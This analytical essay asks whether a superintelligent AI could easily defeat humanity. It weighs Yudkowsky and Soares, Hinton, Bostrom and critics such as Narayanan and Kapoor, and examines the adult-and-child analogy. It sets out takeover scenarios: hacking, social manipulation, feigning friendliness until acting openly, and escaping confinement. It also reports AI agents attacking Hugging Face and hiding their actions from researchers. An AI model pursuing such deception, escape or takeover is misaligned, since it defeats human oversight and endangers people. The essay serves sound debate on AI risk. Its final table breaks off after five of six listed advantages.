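# Would a much more intelligent AI find humanity easy to destroy? The argument and the analogy of adults and small children

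## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Several well-known researchers and writers believe that such a system could destroy humanity, or take control away from it, without great difficulty. This is a claim about capacity, meaning what the AI could do if it tried, regardless of what it wants. People who make this claim often compare humanity to small children facing an adult.

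Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the claim most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to the publisher's description of the book, an artificial superintelligence "would crush us" in a conflict, and the contest "wouldn't even be close". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for work on neural networks, agrees. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quotes him on a superintelligent AI that came to see people as an obstacle: "It could easily get rid of us."

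The journalist Kelsey Piper also accepts the capacity claim, partly because she is a parent and knows how badly a five-year-old's schemes fare against an adult. Her agreement is telling because she doubts so much else in the book. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a 2025 review in The Argument, she writes that she agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years.

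### Four questions that people run together

"Will AI kill us all?" bundles four questions, and people who answer the whole bundle at once tend to talk past each other.

One question is whether anyone will build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that someone will. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) sets out their reasons: some company executives openly plan to do it and stand to profit, AI systems may come to automate AI research itself, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below the level of biological ones. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport counts himself among the critics who argue that progress is stalling well short of that point. Piper guesses that the leading laboratories will end up with systems that are superintelligent in some respects and far from it in others.

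Another question is whether the AI would have goals that conflict with ours. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would work out that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton still worries that the smart one may take control because that is the quickest way to get things done.

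The capacity claim concerns whether the AI could win. Hinton separated this from the question of goals in One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who needs to be sure the cub won't want to kill when it grows up, because it will be able to. "It'll have the ability, it mustn't want to," he said of superintelligent AI. Hinton sees no chance of building an AI smarter than us that lacks the ability to kill us, so he puts all his hope in shaping what it wants.

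The last question is whether anyone would stop it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that shuts down any research that could lead to superintelligence. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Kraus complains that the book sometimes assumes society won't react as superintelligence approaches, when the lead-up could easily include job losses, deepfake scams and other disruptions alarming enough to provoke a response.

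The last two questions are separate, but the answer to one affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a fictional AI, Sable, which steals a copy of itself from its makers and takes over the world. Kraus points out that people could have made each obstacle in the story harder for Sable to overcome, for instance with tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories. Whether an AI could win depends on the obstacles it faces, which people can change before the AI exists.

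### One premise among five

Piper breaks the book's case into premises. She finds three that Yudkowsky and Soares state and defend at length:

1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. Such an AI would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.
3. Every existing plan for preventing our extinction will fail.

She finds two more that run through the book with hardly any defence:

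4. Nobody can, in the near term, build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals. A machine that is superb at answering questions honestly, and has no aims beyond that, is not an option.
5. Waiting for further warning signs makes no sense, because plenty have already appeared.

Only the first of these premises is the capacity claim. A reader can fully accept it and still expect things to go well, most easily by rejecting the fourth premise. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about that premise. As she sees it, critics imagine a much better version of ChatGPT, and few imagine that we will build a hostile machine and then outsmart it. On the second premise, she was unsure both before and after reading the book whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares don't prove their case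 on the fifth.

Piper accepts the first premise for an AI that can do anything any human has ever done and can also form long-term goals and carry out long-term plans. She is not granting it for a system that answers questions brilliantly but has no plans of its own. Her version of the capacity claim is therefore about an agent, and it applies to what the companies actually build only if the fourth premise is true.

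Piper calls this premise the strongest argument in the book. But Kraus, who is also a sympathetic reader, lists it among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, because, he writes, "intelligence is not the same as power".

### Intelligence and power

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by two kinds of work it does. *Prediction* is anticipating what will happen, and *steering* is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. A commuter does both when she guesses which road will be jammed and chooses the turns that will get her home.

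*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, explains why the two halves of intelligence, prediction and steering, behave differently. Predictions can be checked against reality. The usual method is to score a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever then happened. Someone who thinks rain is 80 percent likely gets the best average score by saying 80 percent, because if she says 100 and the day stays dry, the penalty is infinite. Two minds with the same information will therefore tend towards the same predictions as they improve. Steering has no such standard because the destination is a free choice, so two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. On this definition, knowing how intelligent a system is tells you little about where it is heading, so the claim about capacity can be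 separated from any claim about motives.

A system also doesn't need to resemble a human brain to meet the definition. The stock market and the chess program Stockfish are each intelligent in one narrow domain, because the market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual and Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human player.

Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral dissertation gives a related definition of intelligence: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Manning's textbook chapter *Safe Superintelligence*). In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he used to define it in much the same way, until someone pointed out that such a definition makes Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin achieved a great many of his goals, but he did so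 with a state, an army and a secret police.

We can distinguish intelligence from power by holding resources fixed. Intelligence is the skill that explains why two people who start from the same position with the same means get different results. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against opposition, and it depends on resources, position and allies as well as on intelligence. A head teacher, for example, can cancel the school trip over the objections of a cleverer colleague. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. If intelligence meant power, the capacity claim would be true by definition and uninformative. Because the two differ, anyone who makes the claim has to show how an AI would use its intelligence to gain power.

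### How much smarter, and what counts as winning

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the word "superintelligence", defined it in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a phrase that TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in a wiki entry on the term. His list of fields includes social skills as well as scientific creativity and general wisdom. A chess computer that beats everyone alive doesn't meet the definition because, as an older MIRI Q&A notes, it can't play other games. A superintelligence would be more like a new colleague who is a better lawyer than the firm's lawyers, a better negotiator than its sales team, and better than the staff of every other department at their own work.

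Yudkowsky and Soares use two very different thresholds. Their formal definition requires the AI to exceed every human at almost every mental task, but elsewhere they describe something "smarter than humanity collectively". An AI might outdo every individual and still fall short of what people manage in large organisations, just as the best aircraft engineer in the world could not design a modern airliner alone, though a few thousand lesser engineers can do it together. The capacity claim is far easier to defend for an AI that passes the higher threshold, so anyone arguing for it should say which threshold they mean.

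Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead, in technology or by other means, large enough to let one agent dominate the world. A supermarket has a similar advantage in a small town if it can undercut every other shop until they close. Having the best prices this year is not enough, because its rivals could still catch up.

*Takeover* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not people survive. Survivors might live comfortably, but they would no longer be in charge. If an AI took control to get things done, as in Hinton's example, that would be a takeover even if it harmed nobody.

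*Extinction* is the death of every human. It is a much stricter outcome than takeover or the collapse of civilisation. Survivors of a collapse might rebuild, but extinction is permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction, as their title makes plain, although AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives loss of control as the default outcome they argue for. An argument that establishes loss of control may not establish extinction.

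### Faster, better and more numerous

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three things that "much more intelligent" can mean. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *quality* superintelligence thinks better, and reaches conclusions that people would miss no matter how long they had. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything humans can now achieve.

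The argument that an AI could think much faster than people starts from hardware. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, signals in a digital computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. A computer could then finish the same computation as a brain in a millionth of the time, provided it had a million times the computing power per second, which is a demanding condition. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares say that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. Even at a thousand times human speed, an AI could do 8,000 hours of thinking, or about eleven months' worth, while a human opponent slept for eight hours.

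The argument for quality is less direct, since nobody has seen a mind of that kind. AISafety.info argues that evolution can't plan ahead and that humans were the first generally intelligent design that worked, so we have little reason to think we are near the best one. The birth canal limits the size of a human head, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Engineers can also try kinds of algorithm that evolution never did.

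Training a large model takes so much computing power that the same machines can afterwards run huge numbers of copies of it, and the copies can share what they learn far more easily than people can. Together they could do more than any one copy, just as a hospital treats illnesses that no single doctor on its staff could handle. AISafety.info likens such a system to a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses, but concedes that it would not be infinitely intelligent or able to solve every problem.

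The analogy of an adult among small children illustrates only one of these advantages. Adults plan better than five-year-olds and know more, but they don't think a thousand times faster, and in a nursery they are outnumbered.

### Where the claim comes from, and which systems it concerns

The argument starts with a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He mentioned the danger only briefly, writing that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky began trying to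 build a superintelligence in 2000, realised by 2001 that it might not act in humanity's interests, and by 2003 saw how hard it would be to ensure that it did. His essays over the next two decades brought the argument to programmers and philosophers, and Bostrom's 2014 book gave it an academic form and much of its vocabulary. As late as 2016, *Superintelligence FAQ* conceded that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

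By late 2026 AI systems could do much more. In July hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ma reports that Hinton observed that the agents conspired to hide their actions from human researchers. In September Anthropic said that its Claude AI had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Kennedy writes that superintelligence had still not arrived in November, though Hinton thought AI was close to developing its own successors without human help.

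Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI beyond all of these. According to Kraus, their concern is AI that would reason and plan far better than the most capable people in history, not any system that existed when their book came out. An agent's mistakes in 2026 are therefore not evidence against their claim.

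## The argument from intelligence to power, premise by premise

Getting from "much smarter" to "would win" takes several steps. The philosopher David Chalmers once asked whether anyone had set out the case for AI catastrophe as an explicit argument, with premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a reply to him, concedes that people who expect the worst did not get there by crisp deduction. Many separate pieces of evidence persuaded them, and the pieces that mattered most differ from person to person. A numbered version still helps, because it shows a doubter which step to attack. For the capacity claim alone, it goes like this:

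1. The AI is far more capable than humans.
2. Its advantage covers the skills that decide conflicts, such as strategy, invention and persuasion.
3. Some physically possible means of defeating humanity exists.
4. The AI can get hold of that means from where it starts, even though people try to stop it.

If all four premises hold, an AI that tried to destroy humanity would succeed. But the last premise can fail even when the other three hold. A brilliant general in a prison cell, for example, may outthink every guard and know exactly which weapons would free her, but still have no way to get them.

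### What advocates argue for and what they assume

Advocates argue for the first premise at length. Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, MIRI's *AGI ruin*, opens with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Within about a day it surpassed everything people had worked out about the game, so human skill was evidently not a ceiling. Yudkowsky also argues that a better mind would need less evidence to learn the same thing. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at most halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen bits could pick out one possibility from about a million. Yudkowsky thinks the theoretical limits on learning are far above what people achieve. *The Power of Intelligence* adds that it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were near the maximum.

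The argument does not require an AI that rewrites itself in a runaway loop. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares called self-improvement plausible but "not central at all" to his case. Newport objects that nobody has explained how to build such a capable machine. His main example, coding models that struggled to get past simple demos, is out of date. Whether anyone will build such an AI is also a separate question from whether it could easily destroy humanity.

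The second premise, about the skills that decide conflicts, gets less argument. The fullest treatment is Bostrom's. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI bent on taking control might use, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises:

- *Intelligence amplification*: making itself smarter.
- *Strategising*: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- *Social manipulation*: winning support and persuading people to release it.
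- *Hacking*: stealing computing hardware, money and infrastructure.
- *Technology research*: creating military force and means of surveillance.
- *Economic productivity*: earning money to pay for everything else.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-hack any individual would not qualify if the world's security teams, working together with all their tools, could still keep it out. He also thinks an AI could use one strength to gain others. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks.

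The list sets out what an AI would need but doesn't show that a very intelligent AI would have it. Soares comes closest to showing this when he says he is worried about whatever ability took humans from living naked on the savannah to building chip factories. A machine with that ability could do science, develop technology and build its own infrastructure. This is a good reason to expect superhuman invention, but a weaker reason to expect superhuman persuasion, because persuasion also depends on the listener.

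The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading-group guide quotes, doubts the link between intelligence and power more generally. Bostrom expects the relation of a supercomputer to us to be like that of a man to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse, but its plans don't threaten mice.

Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of their effort on the last two premises. *We'd Lose*, a page of their book's online supplement, lists questions that the chapter of the same name takes up, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, whether the book relies on impossible science-fiction technology, and whether a decisive lead would take a long time to develop. Yudkowsky's usual example of a physically possible means is nanotechnology. On the AI's ability to acquire such means, he asserts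 a general principle in *AGI ruin*: a powerful enough mind with a reasonable channel to the outside world could, without difficulty, build up overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI avoids opposition by planning in secret, pretending to be friendly, and acting openly only at the end.

Other writers pass over this premise quickly. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, suggests that a superintelligence could use any electronic device "within reach" as its fingers, from laboratory equipment to nuclear warning systems. But the fourth premise has to establish how much would be within reach. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* distinguishes "keyholder" power from power gained by skill. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Aragorn rules because he is the heir, and being cleverer than Aragorn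 would not make anyone else king. A wizard or a hacker gains power by knowing how things work. An AI starts with whatever keyholder power people give it and must gain the rest by skill.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Sceptics often ask how exactly the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can be confident of the result without knowing the method. Under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, their supplement describes a match against the chess engine Stockfish 17. They could easily predict that Stockfish would win, but not which moves it would make, since that would require being at least as good at chess. They expect that as an AI steering the real world gets smarter, it will likewise become easier to predict that it will reach its goal, even as its actions become harder to predict.

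This can look paradoxical, because the result of a game follows from the moves. But although the rules of chess determine what every possible sequence of moves leads to, nobody can see all of it, and a stronger player sees more. If a beginner leaves her queen undefended, we assume she blundered, but if Stockfish does it, we look for the trap and raise our estimate of its chances of winning.

Yudkowsky made the point years earlier about Garry Kasparov, in *Belief in Intelligence*. If asked to guess Kasparov's next move, Yudkowsky could only name the best move he could find himself, and he would name the same one for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the outcome he expects. A reader commenting on the essay added that predicting this outcome requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win, whereas the odds at each bounce are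 enough to work out where a pinball ends up. The capacity claim meets that requirement because it concerns what the AI could do if it tried.

The comparison depends on other assumptions, though. Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and even an engine loses if it gives away enough of them. We have also watched engines beat people thousands of times. Finally, chess is a game that a better player can win, whereas in noughts and crosses a careful ten-year-old can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. So we can predict the winner from skill alone only if we know that the position is winnable. For an AI facing humanity, that is the claim made by the third and fourth premises. Stockfish illustrates how someone could know the outcome without knowing the moves, but it doesn't show that those premises are true.

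### One workable route is enough

Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology scenario a "lower-bound model". It describes one method that he believes physics allows, and he reasons that a better planner could use that method or others that he can't think of. He isn't predicting that an AI would choose this one.

Suppose each plan that people have thought of has some probability of working, and the highest of these is *p*. If the AI can consider all of these plans and some others, and can judge them at least as well as we can, then its best plan works with a probability of at least *p*, because adding options to a list never makes the best option worse. The objection that a clever AI would do something quite different therefore supports Yudkowsky's case.

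However, the bound is high only if the plan behind it is likely to work. Suppose the best plan anyone has described turns out to need decades of laboratory work that the AI couldn't do unnoticed. Then *p* falls to almost nothing, and Yudkowsky can no longer use that scenario to show that the AI would win. The critic still hasn't shown that the AI would lose, because a better plan might exist.

Having several routes to power helps an AI, but what the routes have in common matters at least as much as how many there are. *AGI ruin* mentions a number of them. An AI might gain unauthorised access to the internet and pay people to act for it, build something smarter than itself on machines it has hacked, or learn to manipulate anyone it can talk to. If an AI had five such routes, each with a one-in-five chance of working, and they succeeded or failed independently, the probability that all five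 would fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The AI would then succeed about two times in three. But if all five routes depended on months of undetected preparation, good monitoring could block them all, and the AI's chances might be hardly better than one in five.

### The argument from ignorance

Some critics think the appeal to unknown methods hides the lack of an argument. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a sceptic's essay from 2026, restates the case for doom in numbered steps and calls the step where humans are too outclassed to mount a defence an "argument from ignorance". Such an argument treats our inability to rule something out as a reason to believe it. The essay cites the book's example of the Aztecs, who couldn't comprehend the threat that Spanish ships represented. Advocates do consider it impossible to predict precisely what would follow once a superintelligence escaped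 human control, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

The sceptic can also object that nothing could count against the claim. When shown that one method fails, the advocate replies that the AI would find another, and when shown an AI that failed, replies that it wasn't a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky anticipated the first half of this. In *Belief in Intelligence* he asks whether his belief in Kasparov's skill is "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance". It isn't, because a totally ignorant person would have no view about who wins, while someone who believes in Kasparov's skill expects him to beat almost everyone, and a few losses to amateurs would prove her wrong. Someone can also be right about the result without knowing the method, since a cavalry officer in 1825 could not have named the weapons of a modern army but would still have lost to them.

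This answers the charge that the claim has no content, but it does much less to show that the claim is true. We trust Kasparov and Stockfish because of their records, and no superintelligence has a record against a civilisation. Yudkowsky doesn't think we could ever compile such a record, because he expects the first real defeat to kill everyone. People can still test the premises separately and at lower stakes. They can measure whether AI systems out-argue or out-plan well-organised teams of people, and whether a system trying to escape a secure environment can get past the people defending it. If capable systems kept failing these tests as they improved in other ways, advocates ought to become less confident. Until results from such tests accumulate, the capacity claim is a forecast that rests on partial evidence. It may well be correct, but the absence of a named method is a good reason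 to be less certain of it than most of us are about Stockfish.

### When the definition does the work

One can get from intelligence to power more quickly by defining intelligence in terms of power. Torres writes that "intelligence yields power", because smarter organisms are better at reshaping their surroundings to get what they want. If that is what "smarter" means, the claim is true by definition.

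*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an online essay from July 2026, openly makes power part of what "intelligence" means. It traces the word to the Latin for "choose between", and defines it as whatever allows you to choose what happens even against active opposition. By this definition, it argues, building an AI more intelligent than all humans is the same as giving up control to it, with "no extra argument steps necessary".

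The conclusion follows from this definition, but the difficulty is now in the first premise. To know that an AI is more intelligent than humanity in this sense, we would have to know that it could get its way against humanity, which is what the argument was supposed to show. No exam result or mathematical proof could establish this.

If intelligence instead means skill at solving problems, we can test the first premise by giving AI systems problems to solve. The fourth premise then needs separate evidence, because a system might solve every problem we set it and still be unable to overcome people who control the buildings, the electricity and the armies. Either definition is acceptable if the writer uses it throughout. It is a mistake to show that AI will be more intelligent than us using the problem-solving definition, and then conclude that it would win by treating intelligence as the ability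 to get one's way.

The July essay makes this switch when it says that children have generally been smarter than their parents, and that today "probably the smartest people aren't in charge". Both remarks make sense if intelligence is a mental ability. Under the essay's own definition they can't be right, because the people in charge would be the most intelligent, and a father who sends his child to bed against her will would be more intelligent than she is.

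The essay has a second argument that doesn't depend on the definition. Its author thinks an AI would only need to be slightly and consistently better than us at nearly everything, not a god. The example is loosely based on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, with ratings that run up to about 14,000. The author supposes that every extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning. A top player who joins a match at the 2,000 level is eight steps above the others, so her team's odds of winning are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561 to 1. The true figure may be higher, because experts no longer make the mistakes that weaker players could exploit.

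Eight steps is a large advantage, though. A player only one step ahead has odds of 3 to 1, so she still loses a quarter of her matches. The rules also give both teams equal starts, so the example doesn't show whether an AI could overcome a bad start.

A small edge can still be decisive over many contests if the winnings add up. Someone who wins 51 percent of her bets has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets of equal size. This seems to me the best version of the essay's argument, but it depends on the loser continuing to play. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* argued about a similar case, in which an AI is so good at trading shares that it gradually acquires a large part of the world's wealth. One of them replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let a single trader become that dominant.

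### Intelligence is not power

People who reject the capacity claim often point out that the cleverest people don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power is linked even more weakly to abstract reasoning ability than to height. A president is powerful because the government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us here because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning alone. He doesn't conclude that humans will stay on top, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outwitting the rest of us.

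Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, is often counted on this side, but his best-known argument is about motives. In a 2015 passage that Torres quotes, he defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and adds that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Someone could accept this argument along with all four premises. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, likewise argues mainly that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. His observation that the smartest people are mostly not in charge does concern capacity, and it is close to Patel's.

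The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think the word "intelligence" has confused the discussion, and that we should talk about capability and power instead. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans today have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, we are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

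Narayanan and Kapoor then split the feared sequence into two steps. Growing capabilities might give AI systems more power, and more power might lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they argue that people who fear superintelligence give up on preventing the first step and rely on giving a powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Engineers can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, published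 in Persuasion, Francis Fukuyama gives the example of product designers, who have to try things out on real materials however clever they are.

This is mainly an attack on the fourth premise of the numbered argument, but they also attack the second. They expect AI to far outperform humans at only a few real-world mental tasks, mostly ones like chess where speed of calculation matters. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that persuasion experiments are weak evidence about the latter because the subjects have little at stake. In one set of tests, some subjects only reported whether they believed a claim, and others could be persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any AI. It is much harder to persuade a guard to open a door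 when he could lose his job for it.

I'm persuaded by the objection to the fourth premise that limits could hold an AI back, but less persuaded that they will, because they work only if people maintain them. According to a Carnegie Endowment podcast summary, Kapoor thinks capable systems still need human and institutional choices before they can wield real power. People may make those choices badly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that companies and governments are racing towards superhuman AI because they believe intelligence is power and each wants that power. This race gives them strong reasons to allow their systems more access than is safe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that companies don't yet contain their agents reliably, although breaking into a company is a long way from overpowering a state. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis,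 which is a large omission when the question is who would win a conflict.

### Small gaps and large ones

When critics point out that clever people aren't in charge, defenders of the capacity claim reply that humans differ from each other only a little, so we can't learn much from comparing them about what a much larger difference would do. For example, knowing which professional basketball player is tallest doesn't help much in guessing who is the best, because almost all of them are tall, but nobody concludes that height is useless in basketball. One of Patel's readers makes a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A commenter on *Against intelligence* argues that even if raw intelligence counts for little among humans, we shouldn't expect that to hold for a mind far outside the human range.

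The reply rebuts a bad argument against the capacity claim but doesn't give a good argument for it. If we can't use comparisons among humans to infer what happens outside the human range, we also can't use them to infer that power keeps rising with intelligence beyond that range.

In *What is the justification behind the concept of a decisive strategic advantage?*, a forum discussion, someone asks why a superintelligence should be able to conquer the world when nations and corporations can't. One participant answers with a thought experiment about a nation of 300 million people who are all as capable as Elon Musk or the mathematician John von Neumann. He thinks this nation would easily win a war with the United States because it would do science faster, use that science to build better weapons and run its forces more competently. Another participant objects that Musk is good at making money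 and running companies, while a war requires much broader abilities. He adds that an AI would need humans to run its infrastructure, at least until machines could do all the industrial work.

The imaginary nation makes it plausible that a large advantage in ability can win a war between otherwise equal nations. But it starts with 300 million citizens, a territory and an army, a position that an AI would have to acquire. Copies of the AI could supply the population, as one of Patel's readers suggests, but they would need computers to run on, which would initially belong to someone else.

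Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued against Narayanan and Kapoor that evolution on the African savannah did not select our ancestors for skill at forecasting contests, so we have no reason to think human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never took biology to be the limit. They are comparing an AI with trained teams of people who have tools, including AI tools, so progress in AI often improves both sides. Their reply is fair for elections and most other ordinary forecasting. In a conflict with a superintelligence, it holds only if the people have AI tools nearly as good as their opponent and can trust those tools not to work against them.

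## Adults and small children: what the analogy shows

Adults differ too little from one another to show what a very large gap in ability would do. An adult and a small child differ much more, and most of us have seen how contests between them go, so they are a natural comparison for anyone who believes the capacity claim. But writers use the comparison to make several different points, and much of an adult's advantage over a child has nothing to do with intelligence.

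### Candy, superglue, a prison cell and a job interview

Hinton made the comparison on 30 January 2025 on LBC's *Tonight with Andrew Marr 30/01*, a British current affairs programme, while explaining why he doubts that AI will remain just a tool once it is cleverer than us. Heren reports in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans* that he said an adult could easily persuade a group of three-year-olds to hand over power: "You just tell them you get free candy for a week".

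Hinton used the analogy of three-year-olds again on 12 August at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'* reports that he was attacking the idea, which he blamed on "tech bros", that humans can stay dominant and keep AI submissive. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* gives a muddled version of one line. In it, Hinton asks his listeners to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds while also working for them, and adds that the children could easily "get around you if they were smarter". Taken literally, this makes the children the more intelligent side. He presumably meant that an adult working for toddlers could easily get around them. Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, paraphrases the talk more clearly, saying that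 AI systems might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy.

Piper's children are a little older, and her stories in The Argument are about their schemes. A five-year-old is astounded when a parent works out what happened from a pool of superglue on the floor, more on the child's hands and none left in the garage. Young children lie to one parent about what the other said, not realising that parents can text each other. A child who tries to trap her parents in their room so she can eat ice cream in peace fails because she doesn't know what trapping them would take. Piper thinks many plans to imprison or deceive a superintelligence are like a cookie raid staged by a crowd of five-year-olds.

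In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017), a physicist at MIT, uses the analogy mainly to show that an AI might want to escape from its makers even if it shared their goals. He asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over five except one woman, and that a group of kindergartners has locked her in a cell and told her to help humanity flourish. She wants that too, but the children make it maddeningly slow. They won't let her out to show them how to plant food, and she has to teach them to read before she can write them instructions. They won't bring her power tools because they can't tell whether she could use them to escape. Tegmark bets that she would try to break out for the children's own good. She might force the door, sweet-talk a guard, or ask for a fishing rod to give fishing lessons and then use it to hook the keys.

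In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, told the story from the child's side. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. He must hire a grown-up to run the company, manage his money and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where he'll live. He can't see CVs or call referees, so he must rely on an interview or work trial that he designs himself. Some applicants really want to help, some only want to please him in the short run, and some are after his wealth. Cotra argues that the people testing an AI may also be unable to tell which kind they have.

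Piper's stories show adults seeing through children's schemes and getting out of their traps. Hinton's version is about persuasion, Tegmark's is about escape, and Cotra's is about how easily an adult could mislead a child about her own motives. Someone can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. For example, children might find it hard to lock their grandfather in a bedroom but easy to fool him about how many biscuits he has given them.

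### Hurting children and controlling them

None of these adults sets out to hurt the children. Tegmark's prisoner wants them to flourish, and even Cotra's worst applicants only want the money and power. But the capacity claim concerns an AI that tries to destroy humanity, so a closer parallel would be a childminder who wanted to harm the children.

An adult could obviously kill a group of small children, but we would learn very little about intelligence from her success. She weighs about four times as much as a five-year-old, and the children trust her and eat what she gives them. A stupid adult or a large dog could hurt them as easily as a brilliant adult could, even though a five-year-old is better than a dog at nearly every mental task.

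Controlling a small child is harder than harming one. A toddler can make his whole family late by refusing to put on his shoes. His mother is far more intelligent and could easily hurt him, but she needs his cooperation, and he can refuse it without having any plan. So even if an AI could easily harm people, it wouldn't follow that it could easily make them do what it wanted.

The shoe example does exaggerate the difficulty, because the mother is holding back. She loves her son, so she won't terrify him, and she wants him to learn to dress himself. An adult who didn't care about him could use threats. Cleverness also helps. Parents find that asking a child whether he wants the red shoes or the blue ones works better than asking whether he wants to put on his shoes.

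Getting toddlers to cede power in return for a week's candy, as in Hinton's example, is easier than getting them to put their shoes on every morning, because they have to agree only once and it doesn't matter if they regret it later. An AI's task would resemble Hinton's example if people could hand over control in a single irreversible step, but it would be more like the shoes if the AI needed millions of people to keep working at power stations and chip factories.

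### Where the adult's advantage comes from

An adult has at least six advantages over a small child. A superintelligence would have some of them from the start and would have to acquire the others.

| Advantage | What it does for the adult | Would an AI start with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and strength | She can pick the child up and carry him away from the glue | No, it would need machines or people to act for it |
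| Knowledge | She knows that glue sticks to hands | Yes, for most of what people have written down |
| Planning | She thinks about tomorrow while he thinks about ice cream | Yes, by assumption |
| Legal authority | If he runs away, the police bring him back to her | No |
| Tools | She has a phone, a car, a bank card and the keys | Only the ones that people connect it to |
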